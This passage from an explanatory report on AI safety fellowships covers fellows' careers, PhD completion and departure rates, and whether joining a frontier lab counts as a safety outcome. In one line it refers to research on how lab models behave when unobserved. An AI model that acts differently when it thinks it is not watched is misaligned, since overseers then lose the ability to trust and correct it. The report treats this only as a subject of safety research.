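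Janner went from Berkeley to OpenAI, where by April 2025 he was working on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. His page doesn't mention safety. When he won the award in 2018, he wanted to reproduce people's flexible problem-solving in machines, so he seems to have kept the same interest. The fellowship let him choose his own research, so he broke no promise.

Gauthier moved the other way. He spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI before his PhD at MIT, with Ilya Sutskever among his advisors. Since September 2023, he has been a postdoc in San Francisco, building computer models of how people understand and produce speech and comparing them with brain activity. Some of this involves working out what a speech model has learned internally, a skill an interpretability team could use.

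### Students who leave before finishing

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety students quit their PhDs. The cases mentioned earlier, such as Jan Wehner in Germany and the MATS alum who was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, don't show how common this is.

At least eight of the ten fellows in the table have finished their PhDs, including at least five of the seven from 2018. Duan, whom the Future of Life Institute first listed at Cambridge, is still a student, and Bosch's page doesn't mention Berkenkamp's degree. None of the ten is known to have quit.

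The completion rate is probably overstated, because a student who left for a lab after two years would be hard to find and so is more likely to be among the missing 14. The 2018 fellows also did most of their degrees before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Companies had less reason in those years to pay a student "high six-figure" sums to drop out, so the fellows' record is weak evidence about students who start in 2027.

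The general surveys don't provide a completion rate. The Computing Research Association's 63 departments enrolled roughly 1,230 new computer science PhD students in 2020 and awarded 1,351 doctorates in 2025, which would imply an impossible completion rate of 110%. Each graduating class includes people who started in different years, and some students probably enter by other routes, such as transferring from a master's. Calculating a proper rate would require following one entering class until every student had finished or left.

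Fellowship funders could easily track departures, because they stop paying when a student leaves. The Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) must know how many fellows gave up their awards early and in which year. If they also recorded why, they would have the only decent numbers on safety students leaving for labs.

A student who leaves a PhD early isn't necessarily a loss to safety. Someone who quits in the third year to join a lab's alignment team may do more safety research over the next three years than they would have at the university. A record of leavers would be useful only if it included what they did next, and people would still have to agree on whether the lab was a good place to go.

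### Is a job at a frontier lab a success?

Safety funders and employers disagree about where graduates should work, and one would report as an achievement what another considers harmful. Anthropic publishes the share of its fellows it later hired. The Future of Life Institute thinks that a fellow who moves to Anthropic makes the world worse, even if they join a safety team, and its fellowship has a pay condition that reflects this view. Open Philanthropy didn't take a side and told its fellows to do whatever they thought would most improve the outcome of AI.

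People who favour joining a company point first to its unreleased models, which universities can't access. Safety researchers at a company can also see their work used quickly, as the Anthropic fellow with the method for blocking jailbreaks did. An academic with the same idea might have waited years for a company to notice it.

The Institute objects to the companies more than to the work. A lab that began to push for strong, binding regulation would presumably become an acceptable employer, even if its safety team did exactly the same research as before. The Institute's concern seems to be that skilled people help the company win a race it shouldn't be running, not that the research itself is harmful.

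Safety work can do that fairly directly. A company will struggle to sell a model that insults customers or explains how to make weapons, so a researcher who fixes this makes the model safer and may also bring forward its release. The Stanford students' DPO method, which also saved companies money, shows how closely safety and commercial benefit can be connected.

Much of the disagreement is about what the company would have done without the researcher. If it would have delayed the release until someone solved the problem, solving it speeds up the race. If it would have released the model anyway, the researcher has made a dangerous product less dangerous. Both probably happen, and outsiders can rarely tell which, because they don't see the discussions before a release.

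If a graduate turns down a job on a lab's safety team, the lab may hire someone nearly as good, because these positions attract many applicants. In that case, taking the job does less good than the graduate hopes and refusing it slows the company less than the Institute might hope, which weakens both sides' arguments about equally.

What the graduate would have done instead therefore matters more. Safety advisors are scarce, and on the middle estimate given earlier, each one adds about 0.75 safety students a year. If a graduate who could have become a professor goes to a lab, the field may end up with seven or eight fewer trained people over a decade. Few graduates get the chance of a faculty job, so this applies mostly to the strongest. For the rest, the alternative to a lab might be a nonprofit, a postdoc or an ordinary software job, and the field would lose much less, or even gain, if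 they chose the lab.

Maddison, who doesn't work on safety, lists where six of his former PhD students went. Four joined companies (Huawei, Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines), and two joined Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Someone who thinks the labs do harm can't count every student a professor trains as a gain, because many of them will end up at companies. But an advisor who doesn't work on safety can still train people who go into it, as Maddison did with the two at Transluce.

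Maddison's own position shows that the categories can overlap. In *Biography*, he describes himself as both a research scientist at DeepMind and an assistant professor, and he already worked at DeepMind when he won the fellowship in 2018. The University of Toronto lists him as on leave. He could be counted as an academic success because of his university post or as one of the departures the Institute warns about because of his DeepMind job, although he seems to have done both kinds of work for at least eight years.

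The type of work seems a better test of success than the employer's name. There is a strong case for counting it as a success when a graduate joins a lab to study how its unreleased models behave when unobserved, because hardly anyone outside the lab could do that work. The case is weaker for interpretability research on models that anyone can download, since the same project could be done at a university, with more freedom to publish. A safety graduate who works on a lab's main product doesn't count as a safety outcome, except perhaps through donations from their salary.

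This test is hard to apply because people change teams. A lab can also move a safety researcher to urgent product work without outsiders hearing about it, and the researcher's job title might not change. A funder would need to ask former fellows every year or two what they work on. Among the Open Phil fellows, Collin Burns would have passed the test while he was contributing to OpenAI's Superalignment work. Janner, also at OpenAI, would not have passed, judging by his page as of 2025.
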